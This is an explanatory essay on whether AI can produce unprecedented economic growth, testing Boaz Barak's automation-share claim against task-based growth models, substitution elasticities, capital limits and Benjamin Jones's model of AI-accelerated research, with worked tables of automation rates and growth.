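# Can AI produce unprecedented economic growth if the share of unautomated tasks falls exponentially?

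## The claim and the quantities it uses

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether AI will push growth above that rate or, like earlier technologies, only sustain it. Much of the disagreement is about automation, the transfer of work from people to machines, and in particular about what happens when machines do most but not all of the work.

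In November 2025, the computer scientist Boaz Barak concluded in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, on the blog Windows on Theory, that AI can bring unprecedented growth if and only if its exponential gains in capability make the share of tasks still done by people shrink exponentially too. The claim is definite enough to check, though he offered it with many caveats, including that the economics took him out of his depth.

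The claim links AI capability to growth through the share of tasks left unautomated, because computers have already improved exponentially at some tasks without visibly accelerating growth. Barak notes that Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, corresponds to growth of about 40% a year, yet US economic growth did not change. Charles Jones makes the same point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026): people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert.

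### From capability to growth

Barak's claim assumes that AI capability grows exponentially, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. It also assumes that firms and laboratories then hand those tasks over to AI, and that output grows faster as a result. Each step needs separate evidence, because one can happen without the next.

The usual measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons mainly on software work. Barak assumed, as a round number, that the time horizon doubles every six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a range of four to seven months for the leading models. This doubling time doesn't measure how much human work is left. To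 estimate that, Barak had to assume a particular distribution of task lengths, which he called "very rough and not really justified". With a different distribution, the same growth in capability could produce a much slower fall in human work.

Even when AI can do a task, people may still do it. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if a dollar spent on the machine yields at least as much as a dollar spent on a researcher. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a model of rapid AI adoption, also counts the expense of checking the machine's work, legal liability and the trouble of fitting AI into existing systems. Its central calibration assumes that AI can take over at most 60% of tasks and that the economy uses it for 80% of those, or about 48% of all tasks. These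 assumed figures illustrate how far the share of tasks AI can do may exceed the share it actually does. The forum essay *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* makes the stronger claim that growth depends on deployment, not capabilities. Barak conceded much of this when he called his fast scenario extremely aggressive because it leaves out diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. He also allowed that diffusion might come in sudden jumps.

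Even if firms do hand the tasks over, growth still depends on machine productivity, meaning how much of an automated task one unit of capital (including AI) produces. Barak's closing sentence leaves this out, but the calculation before it includes it. In the model he borrows from Benjamin Jones, machines must take over more tasks and also get much better at them, and progress stalls if either stops. Tadepalli reaches a similar result for AI research carried out with a fixed stock of computing hardware. Handing over more tasks then only spreads the same hardware more thinly, so output per unit of computing has to rise quickly too. In that model, people always keep some tasks, however advanced the technology becomes, yet AI progress can still accelerate. This supports the form of Barak's claim, in which the speed of the fall matters and full automation is unnecessary, but it also means that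 machine productivity has to be tracked along with the human share.

### Tasks, shares and rates

In this literature, a task is a distinct piece of work that goes into producing a good, a service or a research result, such as planting seed in farming or collecting data in research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the list of tasks as fixed. Tilling the soil, for example, remained the same task as farmers went from doing it by hand to using an ox and plough, and then a satellite-guided tractor. Automation happens when producers switch a task from labour to capital. AI is one kind of capital, and the human share of tasks was falling long before AI arrived.

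Because the list of tasks is fixed, Jones and Tonetti have to count work that did not exist in 1900, such as repairing computers, as a new procedure for some older task. If AI creates much new work that only people can do, a model of this kind will tend to leave it out.

The remaining human share is the fraction of tasks that people still do, or one minus the automated share. The automation rate, x, is the proportional rate at which that share shrinks per year. When x is constant, the share falls exponentially, and after t years it equals its starting value multiplied by e^(−xt). Its halving time is then about 0.69/x years. Because x compounds continuously, it is larger than the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over in a year. The difference is negligible when x is small but grows as x rises, so the table gives both numbers.

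| Remaining tasks automated each year | Automation rate (x) | Halving time | Time for the human share to fall from 50% to about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 35 years | about 140 years |
| 9% | 0.095 | about 7 years | about 29 years |
| 75% | 1.39 | 6 months | 2 years |

The last two rows are Barak's. The 75% rate follows from assuming that the human share halves every time the time horizon doubles, and he described it as arguably unrealistic. He suggested 9% as perhaps more reasonable but didn't derive it from any data, so the difference between two years and three decades currently depends on a guess.

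An exponential fall in the share of unautomated tasks slows over time, because it removes the same proportion of the remaining tasks each year, while a linear fall removes the same number of percentage points. If people do half of all tasks, a linear fall of one point a year brings their share to zero in 50 years. An exponential fall of 2% a year begins at the same pace, since 2% of 50 points is one point, but after 50 years people still do about 18% of tasks. The two paths would be hard to tell apart for the first two decades. At year 20, the human share is 30% under the linear fall and about 33% under the exponential one.

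Taken literally, then, Barak's condition is too weak, because any constant x above zero satisfies it, even one too small to affect growth noticeably. Barak reads the history of automation as a slow, roughly linear rise in the automated share, and says that an exponential fall in the unautomated share would break with that pattern. An x of 1.39 certainly would, but an x of 0.02 might not look like a break. A more useful question is how large x must be to produce unprecedented growth, and how long it must stay that large.

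The gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for also matters, and its form matters more than its size. If firms adopt every new capability after a delay of, say, ten years, the whole curve shifts ten years later and x stays the same. But if firms never hand over more than 80% of the tasks that AI can do, people keep at least 20% of tasks even when AI can do everything, and the exponential fall flattens out at that level.

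### Why the last tasks matter

Whether a leftover 20% is a minor obstacle or a hard limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In an example from Benjamin Jones, two equally weighted tasks each have an output of 1, and total output is their average, which is also 1 whichever kind of average is used. The first task then becomes enormously productive while the second stays at 1.

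With a geometric mean, which for two tasks is the square root of their product, a millionfold gain in the first task raises the total a thousandfold, and further gains keep raising it without limit. With a harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of the two reciprocals, the same gain raises the total from 1 to just under 2, and an infinite gain raises it to exactly 2. The first task then takes no time or effort, but the second still takes as long as before.

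The geometric mean corresponds to σ = 1 and the harmonic mean to σ = ½. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even unlimited improvement at some tasks leaves total output finite. Economists call the slow task a bottleneck or a weak link. The size of the limit depends heavily on σ. In the two-task example, improving the first task can at most double the total when σ is ½, quadruple it when σ is ⅔, and raise it about 500-fold when σ is 0.9. At σ = 0, the total equals the smaller of the two outputs, so improving the first task does not raise the total.

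The doubling also assumes that inputs stay where they are. A laboratory that no longer needs to fund the first task can move that half of its budget to the second, which doubles the second task's output and brings the total to 4. Models that allow for this reallocation give larger numbers than models that do not, but the gain is still limited.

Barak uses the harmonic mean with any number of tasks. If people keep a share ρ of the work and machines do the rest at no cost, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/ρ. A human share of one quarter allows a fourfold rise, and each halving of the share doubles the limit. Barak's claim rests on this limit, which also explains why automating a given block of work, however large, does not raise growth permanently. Barak puts software at about 2% of the economy, so automating all of it would add about 2% to output, once. He puts cognitive labour at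 30% or more, and automating 30% would add a little over 40%, or about 3.5% a year for a decade, after which the boost ends. To keep growth high, the human share has to keep shrinking.

The unautomated share also has to shrink quickly. In this simplest case, with inputs held in place, the limit on output rises at the rate x. If the share halved every 35 years, the limit would rise by 2% a year, no faster than US income per person already grows.

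All of this depends on σ being below 1. If σ were 1 or more, a fixed human share would not cap output, and Barak's condition would not be necessary. Benjamin Jones cites estimates of σ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. All are below 1, and the median is about ½. These estimates come from differences in the people who worked on research, not in the machines, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

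### What would count as unprecedented

The 2% record is the natural baseline. Charles Jones's slides for a talk on the same essay plot US income per person in 2024 dollars against a line that rises by 2.0% a year, and the two stay close for well over a century. At that pace, income per person doubles every 35 years and rises about twentyfold in 150. Total output has grown faster, at around 3% a year, because the population has grown too. Income per person has been far from the line in some years, above all in the Great Depression and the recovery during the Second World War, so rapid growth would have to last well beyond a single year to count as a break with the record.

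The record's implications for AI are less obvious. In *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's essay suggests that the economy may have needed all the inventions since 1870 just to keep growing at 2%. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and still not raise the growth rate, because growth would otherwise have slowed.

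Writers on AI use several widely different thresholds for unprecedented growth. Barak says that two extra percentage points of growth would already be unprecedented for the United States. He also uses a higher threshold, a doubling of output within a decade, which takes growth of about 7% a year and would need AI to contribute around five points. Japan grew about that fast after the Second World War, so 7% would be new only for a leading economy. Japan was catching up and could copy existing ideas, whereas a country at the frontier has to find new ones.

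"Explosive growth" usually means that output grows by about 30% a year or more, which doubles an economy in under three years. Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection*, debate whether AI that can do most or all human tasks would cause such growth. Some theorists reserve "explosion" for output that becomes infinite in finite time, as it does in one of the two scenarios that Jones and Tonetti simulate. No real economy can produce infinite output, so in practice such a result means that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

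Benjamin Jones uses a different kind of threshold, calling AI "transformative" if it brings a tenfold rise in the rate of progress. He takes the number from the industrial revolution, which raised growth to roughly 10 to 20 times its pace before 1700. If US income per person grew ten times as fast, it would grow 20% a year. But his model concerns research, and the progress can be in a field as narrow as the treatment of one disease. The model also describes the initial jump in the rate of progress, which may fade as ideas in the field become harder to find. Software research could speed up tenfold and meet his threshold while national growth stayed close to 2%, since even free software would add only about 2% to output.

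## Growth theory: what steady automation does to a whole economy

The limit on how far output can rise, one divided by the human share, assumes that workers stay put when machines take over their tasks. Over decades most of them move to other work, so each further fall in the human share adds more to output. The standard account of this process is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which circulated from 2017 and appeared as a book chapter in 2019. The paper treats AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips.

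### Why a constant x gives constant growth

In the United States, growth and the capital share (the fraction of income that goes to owners of machines and other capital) stayed roughly stable throughout the twentieth century, even as automation spread. Earlier theory implied that both should have risen. In a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, σ equals 1, and long-run growth per person equals the rate of general technical progress divided by the share of tasks that people still do. With general progress of 1% a year, growth would be 1.5% when machines do a third of tasks and 3% when they do two thirds. Aghion and colleagues reconcile theory with the US record by setting σ below 1.

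The model economy has a fixed list of equally important tasks. One unit of capital does one unit of an automated task, and one worker does one unit of any other task. The number of workers never changes, and the economy invests a constant fraction of its output in new capital. The share of tasks not yet automated falls exponentially at rate x.

Call the remaining human share h and the number of workers L. The workers spread evenly over the human tasks, so each task gets L/h of them. When people do half of all tasks, each human task has twice as many workers as it would in a fully manual economy, and when they do a quarter it has four times as many. A smaller h also means fewer weak links holding back the total, which is worth a further factor of (1/h)^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = ½ this factor is simply 1/h, Barak's limit. Multiplying the two effects gives what economists call effective labour:

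effective labour = L × (1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

If h shrinks at the rate x, 1/h grows at the rate x and effective labour grows at x/(1−σ), as Aghion and colleagues show in slides on the chapter. Output also needs capital, which the economy makes from output. Doubling effective labour and capital together doubles output, so in the long run all three grow at the same rate, x/(1−σ). Each halving of the human share eventually multiplies output by 4 if σ is ½ and by about 2.7 if σ is 0.3.

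Automation in this model has the same effect as making workers, rather than machines, more productive, because it concentrates a fixed number of people on fewer tasks while spreading a given stock of capital over more. Workers also keep most of the income. In a simulation that starts with no automation and has effective labour growing at 2% a year, capital's share of income rises to about one third and stays there, even though machines end up doing nearly all the tasks. Automated goods become so cheap that spending on them stops rising as a share of the total. This is a version of the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in 1967, in which services that improve slowly take up a growing part of the economy.

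An exponential fall in the human share therefore produces constant growth, not explosive growth, at a rate set by x. The United States may have had such a fall for decades. Jones and Tonetti used a language model to judge which tasks machines did in each decade, and they estimate that x averaged about 1.7% a year across private business from 1950 to 2023. With their assumed σ of 0.3, the formula gives growth of 2.4% a year, close to the 2.3% growth they find in effective labour. If they are right, Barak's condition already held during a period of ordinary growth.

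The next table inverts the formula to give the x that each growth threshold requires. The rates are continuously compounded, and growth is per person because the model holds the workforce fixed.

| Long-run growth | x needed at σ = 0.3 | Halving time of the human share | x needed at σ = 0.5 | Halving time of the human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.4% | 50 years | 1% | 69 years |
| 7% a year | 4.9% | 14 years | 3.5% | 20 years |
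| 20% a year | 14% | 5 years | 10% | 7 years |
| 30% a year | 21% | 3.3 years | 15% | 4.6 years |

At σ = 0.3, explosive growth therefore requires an x about 12 times the historical estimate, and 7% growth requires an x about three times the estimate. Barak's slower scenario, in which machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, would give growth of roughly 14% at σ = 0.3 and 19% at σ = 0.5. His fast scenario would give 200% or more.

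For growth to keep accelerating, x has to rise. In another simulation by Aghion and colleagues, general technology improves by 2% a year, and automation proceeds at exactly the pace that holds the capital share constant for 150 years. Growth rises at an increasing rate, and the simulation's equations imply that x rises too. The constant-growth result, by contrast, requires automation to be the only form of technical progress. Aghion and colleagues call that assumption too extreme, because tractors and computers keep improving after they replace people.

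### The limit set by capital

The table assumes that the economy can build machines fast enough to do all the work that people give up. A footnote in the chapter, which credits the economist Pascual Restrepo, points out that this can fail. If x is too high relative to investment, the capital share rises to 100% and output becomes proportional to the stock of capital. Raising x further then does nothing for long-run growth, because growth depends only on how fast machines can produce more machines:

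growth = saving rate × machine productivity − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti do not publish a figure for this limit, but their values allow a rough calculation. They assume that the economy invests 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output. They put the capital share at 42% and the automated share of tasks at 81% in 2023. At σ = 0.3, a capital share of 42% implies that output could reach only 1.45 times its actual level if all the human tasks took no effort, because capital would limit it. Dividing 1.45 by 2.5 gives 0.58 units of output a year per unit of capital when capital is spread over 81% of tasks. If it were spread over all tasks, and machines were equally productive at each, the figure would fall to 0.43. Growth would then be 0.20 × 0.43 − 0.05, or about 3.6% a year.

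This is the growth rate of total output, which is already 3% a year in the same calibration. Automating every task would raise it by little more than half a percentage point. The gain is small because a unit of capital yields 0.40 units of output a year today and would yield only 0.43 under full automation, since being able to do more kinds of work does not in itself make machines faster or cheaper at any of it.

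The same ceiling applies well before full automation. With a fixed workforce, it limits growth once x passes about 2.5% a year, since 2.5% divided by 0.7 is 3.6%. If the workforce grows by 1% a year, as Jones and Tonetti assume, the threshold is about 1.8%, barely above their estimate for the past. These figures are calculated from their values and assume that machines are equally productive at all tasks. If machines are worse at the tasks people still do, which is one plausible reason people still do them, the ceiling is lower.

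To lift the ceiling to 30%, either machine productivity would have to rise about fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.75, or the economy would have to invest about 81% of its output with machines no better than today's. Better machines seem the likelier route, and while they keep improving, their rate of improvement adds directly to growth. Suppose that machines could do every task from now on and that their productivity rose by 4% a year, roughly what Jones and Tonetti's figures imply for private business since 1950. Growth would begin at about 7.6% and reach 30% after about 32 years. At 10% a year, the pace their figures imply for the computer industry, growth would begin near 14% and reach 30% in about 11 years. So even after the human share has reached zero, the timing of explosive growth depends on how fast machines improve.

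Jones and Tonetti also explain why automating a task may add very little at first. If a machine improves gradually, a firm switches to it when it costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Aghion and colleagues get growth from automation alone only because, in their model, a task becomes automatable all at once, when capital is already much cheaper than labour for that task.

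Machines would also have to improve at nearly every task, because when σ is below 1, an essential task limits output if it is done slowly, whether by people or machines. Aghion and colleagues contrast computing, which has become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, with power plants, which have made modest gains and are limited by the second law of thermodynamics in how much heat they can turn into work. A very able AI could work on improving power plants, but it would still face that limit.

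Natural resources are another input that the economy cannot build. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider a case where land and other resources receive a constant 5% of income. Full automation then raises capital's share from 33% to 95%, and long-run growth from about 1.5 times the rate of technical progress to 20 times. With technical progress of 1% a year, growth would be 20%. A resource that the economy could not do without, and could not use more efficiently, would eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future, since the resource share is below 5% and not clearly rising, and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the earth's surface.

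Economists disagree more about saving. In The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of published reviews of the chapter, Seth Benzell objects that a constant saving rate has little basis in theory. In his models, young people save out of their wages and retired people spend, so when automation moves income from the young to the old, investment falls. In some cases output ends up lower than without the new technology. Trammell and Korinek agree that saving could go either way. But they show that if full automation comes with steadily improving machines, the return on investment rises so steeply that saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth, unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. Benzell's objection is strongest during a long transition in which wages still supply most savings, and weaker once machines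 can reproduce themselves quickly.

### Where the human share ends up

A constant x implies that the human share shrinks forever without ever reaching zero. Jones and Tonetti set this path beside two others.

Some tasks may stay human permanently. Jones and Tonetti imagine that 5% do, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Output then eventually depends only on the people doing those tasks, and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. A permanent bottleneck would eventually leave growth below its historical rate, even if growth had been very fast before then. The period of fast growth might also be short. At an x of 21%, the rate that 30% growth requires at σ = 0.3, the human share would fall from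 19% to 5% in a little over six years.

At the other extreme, machines take over every task by some date, and growth then follows the capital formula. If machine productivity keeps rising, the growth rate rises without limit, though output stays finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which in their examples also requires machines to do research.

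In the case between these, people always have some tasks left, but their share of tasks approaches zero. If x is constant, growth settles at x/(1−σ). In Jones and Tonetti's full model, x changes because growth provides resources for new ideas, which speed up automation. The same path can then lead to either steady growth or an explosion.

The comparison shows a gap in the "only if" part of Barak's claim. A linear fall to zero is not exponential, but it eventually produces a higher x than any exponential fall. In the earlier example of a one-point fall each year from 50%, x begins at 2%, reaches 10% when the human share is down to 10%, and passes 15% in year 44. Growth would speed up over the last few years until it hit the capital limit. A steady rise in the automated share could therefore end in unprecedented growth, provided that the share reached 100%. An exponential fall would bring the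 faster growth sooner if x were large.

### Why estimates of one-off gains differ so much

Economists also ask how much output would rise if machines permanently took over a fixed amount of work in a single step. Their answers range from a 2% increase to a hundredfold increase. Much of the gap comes from their different assumptions about the displaced workers.

Suppose people do every task in an economy, σ is 0.3, and 95% of tasks become free. If the displaced workers stay idle, output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or 3.6, which is the gain Jones and Tonetti give. If the workers move to the remaining 5% of tasks, each of those tasks gets 20 times as many people, and output rises by a factor of about 72. Few economies could ever gain that much, because machines already do much of the work. In Jones and Tonetti's 2023 figures, people do 19% of tasks and earn 58% of income. From that starting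 point, reaching the same end point would raise output to about 8.5 times its current level.

Jones and Tonetti's two best-known examples keep the displaced workers idle. For software, with σ at ½, they get the same 2% gain as Barak. If everyone and everything now employed in software moved to other work, the gain would be about 4%, which is still tiny. Reallocation matters much more for cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of all labour, earning a third of total income, becomes free at σ = 0.3, and they find a gain of 18%. If the displaced workers can do the remaining human jobs as well as the people already in them, the number of workers per job doubles and output rises by about 48% with the same capital stock. Once capital has grown in step with output, output is about 2.7 times its original level. Retraining half the workforce to full productivity is a strong assumption,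 and accumulating the capital would take years, so 18% is a reasonable guide to the short run but not to the long run.

| What becomes free | σ | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software work, 2% of the economy | 0.5 | +2% | +4% |
| Cognitive work, a third of income | 0.3 | +18% | +48%, and 2.7 times once capital has grown |
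| 90% of tasks | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 95% of tasks | 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The hundredfold figure comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of arguments for and against growth of 30% a year or more. They use it to show that such growth may not require full automation. With a tenth of tasks still unautomated, σ at ½ and all inputs free to move, output rises 100 times, enough for about 17 years of 30% growth. At σ = 0.3, the same formula gives a 27-fold rise, enough for 12 to 13 years.

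Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than their others, with good reason. They have no evidence that the unautomated share would be a tenth. The gain could arrive so slowly that annual growth never reaches 30%. They also treat AI as infinitely productive at the tasks it takes over. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise no more than tenfold, even if every task were automated. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

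That last assumption matters more than anything in the table. With Jones and Tonetti's values, output could rise by only about 19% if machines could do every task but the capital stock and machine productivity stayed the same. Firms would stop automating tasks once machines did about 90% of them, because by then capital would be spread as thinly as labour. Trammell and Korinek describe the same turning point in general terms. When automation outpaces capital, a worker and a machine become interchangeable at the margin, and making machines cheaper to reproduce becomes more valuable than widening the range of tasks they can do.

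### The evidence that σ is below 1

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly for the whole economy. Economists have mostly estimated how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of such estimates with a mean of 0.3, and two more recent studies with values of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu cite another review that gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates overstate σ between tasks. When wages rise, firms can automate more tasks as well as shift the mix of existing ones, so capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

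All the estimates are below 1, which supports the weak-link view, but they vary enough to change the answer. At σ = 0.3, growth of 30% requires an x of 21%. At σ = 0.87, if capital kept up, it would require an x of less than 4%, which is not much more than twice the historical estimate.

Computers offer a more direct check. If computing could easily replace other inputs, the enormous growth in computing power should have raised the share of national income going to its owners. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income paid to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Prices have fallen by more than enough to offset the growth in quantity, as expected when σ is below 1. The data date from December 2024, before most of the recent spending on AI hardware. A sustained rise in the share since then would weaken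 the argument but not refute it, because the share can also rise when computers take over new tasks.

The overall capital share is harder to interpret for the same reason. Benzell argues in The Unjournal that if σ is below 1, capital's share of income should fall as the capital stock grows, yet the measured share has risen. He attributes the rise to growing profits and says the share going to physical capital has shrunk. The model of Aghion and colleagues allows a simpler explanation, in which more capital per worker lowers the capital share, more automation raises it, and either effect can be larger.

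Past estimates of σ also come from a time when machines could not do most human tasks. A machine that could do all of them would make capital a perfect substitute for labour overall, even if the tasks themselves were still just as hard to substitute for one another. Low estimates of σ are evidence that any remaining human tasks will hold output back, but we can't infer from them whether any will remain.

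### New tasks for people

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo do not assume a fixed list of tasks. In their model, researchers can either automate existing tasks or invent new ones that only people can do at first. If both happen at the same pace, the share of tasks done by people stays constant, even over a century of rapid automation, and growth and the capital share remain stable. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that new occupations, such as web developer and data scientist, have offset part of the work lost to machines.

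Jones and Tonetti reply that inventing new tasks makes little sense when every task is essential (σ below 1), because each added task is another weak link and can easily reduce output. They therefore count new work as new procedures for old tasks. Firms choose the cheapest procedure for each task, so a better human procedure raises labour productivity at that task, and the growth in that productivity adds to x/(1−σ).

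This reply is partly bookkeeping, but it has a testable consequence. If new human work were an important source of growth, people's productivity at the tasks they kept should have risen noticeably. Jones and Tonetti find that this productivity, combined with every other source of growth except automation and better machines, contributed at most −0.1% a year in private business since 1950. But this finding depends heavily on their estimate of x. If the true x was half as large, the upper bound rises to 1.1% a year, and new human work could have been an important source of growth. Their model also assumes that tasks never return from machines to people, so it excludes cases where a new human procedure beats an existing machine.

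Trammell and Korinek take a middle position. Much new work is a specialised form of older work, and they suggest that most white-collar professions descend from what might once have been called "scribe" or "philosopher". They still warn that extrapolating from a list of today's tasks can make full automation look much closer than it is, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing. But they think this process has a limit, because people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities. Once machines match all of them, machines can do any new task as soon as someone invents it.

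## Research models: how many years to a tenfold acceleration

AI could raise growth by automating production, and also by speeding up research and development (R&D), which leads to better products and methods across the economy. Research makes up only about 3% of the economy, but its effect on living standards is much larger. In *AI in Research & Development*, a 2026 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones attributes most of the rise in US living standards since 1870 to new ways of doing things, such as crossing the country by jet instead of covered wagon. His 2025 paper models how much AI could speed up R&D, and Barak used the model to estimate how many years a tenfold acceleration would take.

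### What the speed-up depends on

In Jones's model, a laboratory spends a fixed budget to make the fastest possible progress towards some outcome, which can be as narrow as the structure of one protein or as broad as productivity across the whole economy. Researchers can do every task, and machines can do some. Machines include AI, microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. The idea production function, which relates research inputs to the rate of progress, has a σ below 1, so a slow task slows the whole project.

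Three numbers describe the laboratory at the start: γ, the share of research tasks that machines already do; s, the share of the budget that pays for machines; and σ. AI then brings two changes. People keep only a fraction ρ of the tasks they do today, and machine productivity rises by a factor of λ. Written in terms of σ, the initial gain in the rate of progress is

speed-up = [ s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ × λ^(−(1−σ)) + (1 − s) × ρ ]^(−1/(1−σ))

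The first term in the brackets represents the machine tasks and the second represents the human tasks. They add up to 1 before AI changes anything, and research speeds up as their sum falls. Better machines shrink the machine term. Automation shrinks the human term but enlarges the machine term, because machines then do more of the tasks.

In his main example, Jones sets σ at ½, the machines' share of spending at a third and their share of tasks at a half. The formula then simplifies to the version that Barak uses:

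speed-up = 9 / [ (2 − ρ)/√λ + 2ρ ]²

The figure of one third comes from US and OECD statistics, in which labour accounts for about two thirds of R&D spending. The figure of one half is illustrative and not based on data. Together, the figures imply that machines do their current tasks about four times as cheaply as researchers could.

Neither change alone speeds progress up much. Progress speeds up only 2.25 times if machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do but people keep all of theirs. The speedup is the same if machines take over every human task but get no better than they are today. A 1% gain in machine productivity speeds research up by about a third of 1%, and each further gain adds less.

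The two changes together can speed up research far more. With infinitely productive machines, research can go at most 4 times as fast if AI takes over a quarter of the current human tasks, but up to 225 times as fast if it takes over nine tenths. The next table shows how much better machines must become for research to go ten times as fast. Jones reads rounder numbers (a half, 100 and 10) off his chart for the first three rows.

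| Current human research tasks that AI takes over | Rise in machine productivity needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|
| 53% or less | no rise is enough |
| 60% | about 116 times |
| 80% | about 11 times |
| 100% | about 4.4 times |

Jones applies this to a scenario from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a very able AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In Jones's example, even these AIs could not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its human tasks required work outside a computer.

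### Moving the budget

The 1/ρ limit in Barak's Windows on Theory post applies when the funding of each task is fixed. In Jones's formula, the limit is proportional to 1/ρ² because the laboratory can move money between tasks.

Suppose people do every task in a project, and machines then take over three quarters of the tasks at no cost. If each remaining task keeps its old funding, the project goes four times as fast. If the laboratory also moves the money it spent on the automated tasks to the remaining ones, each gets four times its old funding, and the project goes 16 times as fast. In Jones's main example the speedup is 36-fold, because the tasks that machines were already doing become free as well.

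If free machines took over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, a laboratory that began with people doing everything would reach a tenfold speed-up after about 12 years if it could move money from automated tasks to those people still do, and after about 24 if it could not.

Moving money mostly means hiring more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Jones assumes that the laboratory can hire them at current wages because R&D is a small part of the economy. That is reasonable for one laboratory, but if every laboratory wanted more experimentalists at once, their wages would rise and the budget would buy less.

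Researchers also cannot easily switch to whatever is scarce. In his talk, Jones describes a 2025 *Nature* study he co-authored on scientists and inventors who move into new areas. The further they moved from their previous work, the less impact their papers and patents had, and the penalty was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s. The study measured changes of subject, not changes of task within a project, so it applies only indirectly to the model. Still, it suggests that the true gain lies between those in the fixed-funding and free-movement versions.

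### From rates to years

Barak assumes that ρ shrinks and λ grows at constant rates, and asks when the speed-up reaches tenfold. In his aggressive case, machines automate 75% of the remaining tasks each year and become ten times as productive each year. He bases the productivity assumption on the price of running AI at a given level of ability, which has been falling at least that fast. In his slower case, machines automate 9% of the remaining tasks each year. He presented the results as a plot.

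The years in the next table are new calculations from Jones's formula, not readings from Barak's plot. The bottom row uses 1.7%, Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the past automation rate in private business, as a stand-in for the rate in research. The last column uses productivity growth of 3.6% a year, roughly the past rate for machines in the same data.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Machine productivity rises tenfold a year | Doubles every year | Rises 10% a year | Rises 3.6% a year |
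|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (x = 1.39) | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 16 years | 42 years |
| 9% (x = 0.095) | 8 years | 9 years | 21 years | 44 years |
| 1.7% (x = 0.017) | 44 years | 44 years | 53 years | 79 years |

When machines improve quickly, a tenfold acceleration takes about 0.75/x years, slightly longer than the human share takes to halve. Reaching it within ten years requires an x of about 7.5%, and within 20 years about 3.7%. Barak concluded that transformative growth could arrive within one to two decades as long as the rate of automation is "significant". By this calculation, the rate would have to be at least twice the historical estimate.

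Barak also noted that the number of years depends less on the fall in costs than on the rate of automation, and the first two columns support this. Once machines are a thousand times more productive than today, the machine term in the formula is negligible, so improving them further speeds up research by almost nothing. But halving the number of human tasks still makes research nearly four times as fast.

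He thought this might be good news for automating manual work, where costs may fall more slowly. But the right-hand columns show that cost can be ignored only if it falls very fast. If laboratory robots improved by 10% a year instead of doubling, a tenfold acceleration in the 9% case would take 21 years instead of 9. At 3.6% a year, even the most aggressive automation takes 42 years, because research needs machines 4.4 times as productive as today's even after every task is automated.

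### What the starting point assumes

The table counts years from when machines do half of all research tasks. Barak acknowledges that it might take a while to reach that point. If machines currently do only a quarter, reaching half would take another 4 years with the unautomated share falling by 9% a year, or 24 years at 1.7%.

Jones suggests that AI benchmarks could replace his illustrative figure of one half with a measurement. In PaperBench, for example, AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, with the work split into 8,316 separately graded tasks. When Jones wrote in 2025, the best system could do 21% of them. AI has improved a great deal since, but a higher score would not translate directly into a higher machine share. An average score treats every correct answer as equally valuable, but in a project with a low σ, a few failures can ruin the whole. Jones gives the example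 of a rocket, which won't fly if 2% of the system fails. Someone therefore has to check the AI's work, and checking is itself a research task that people may have to do.

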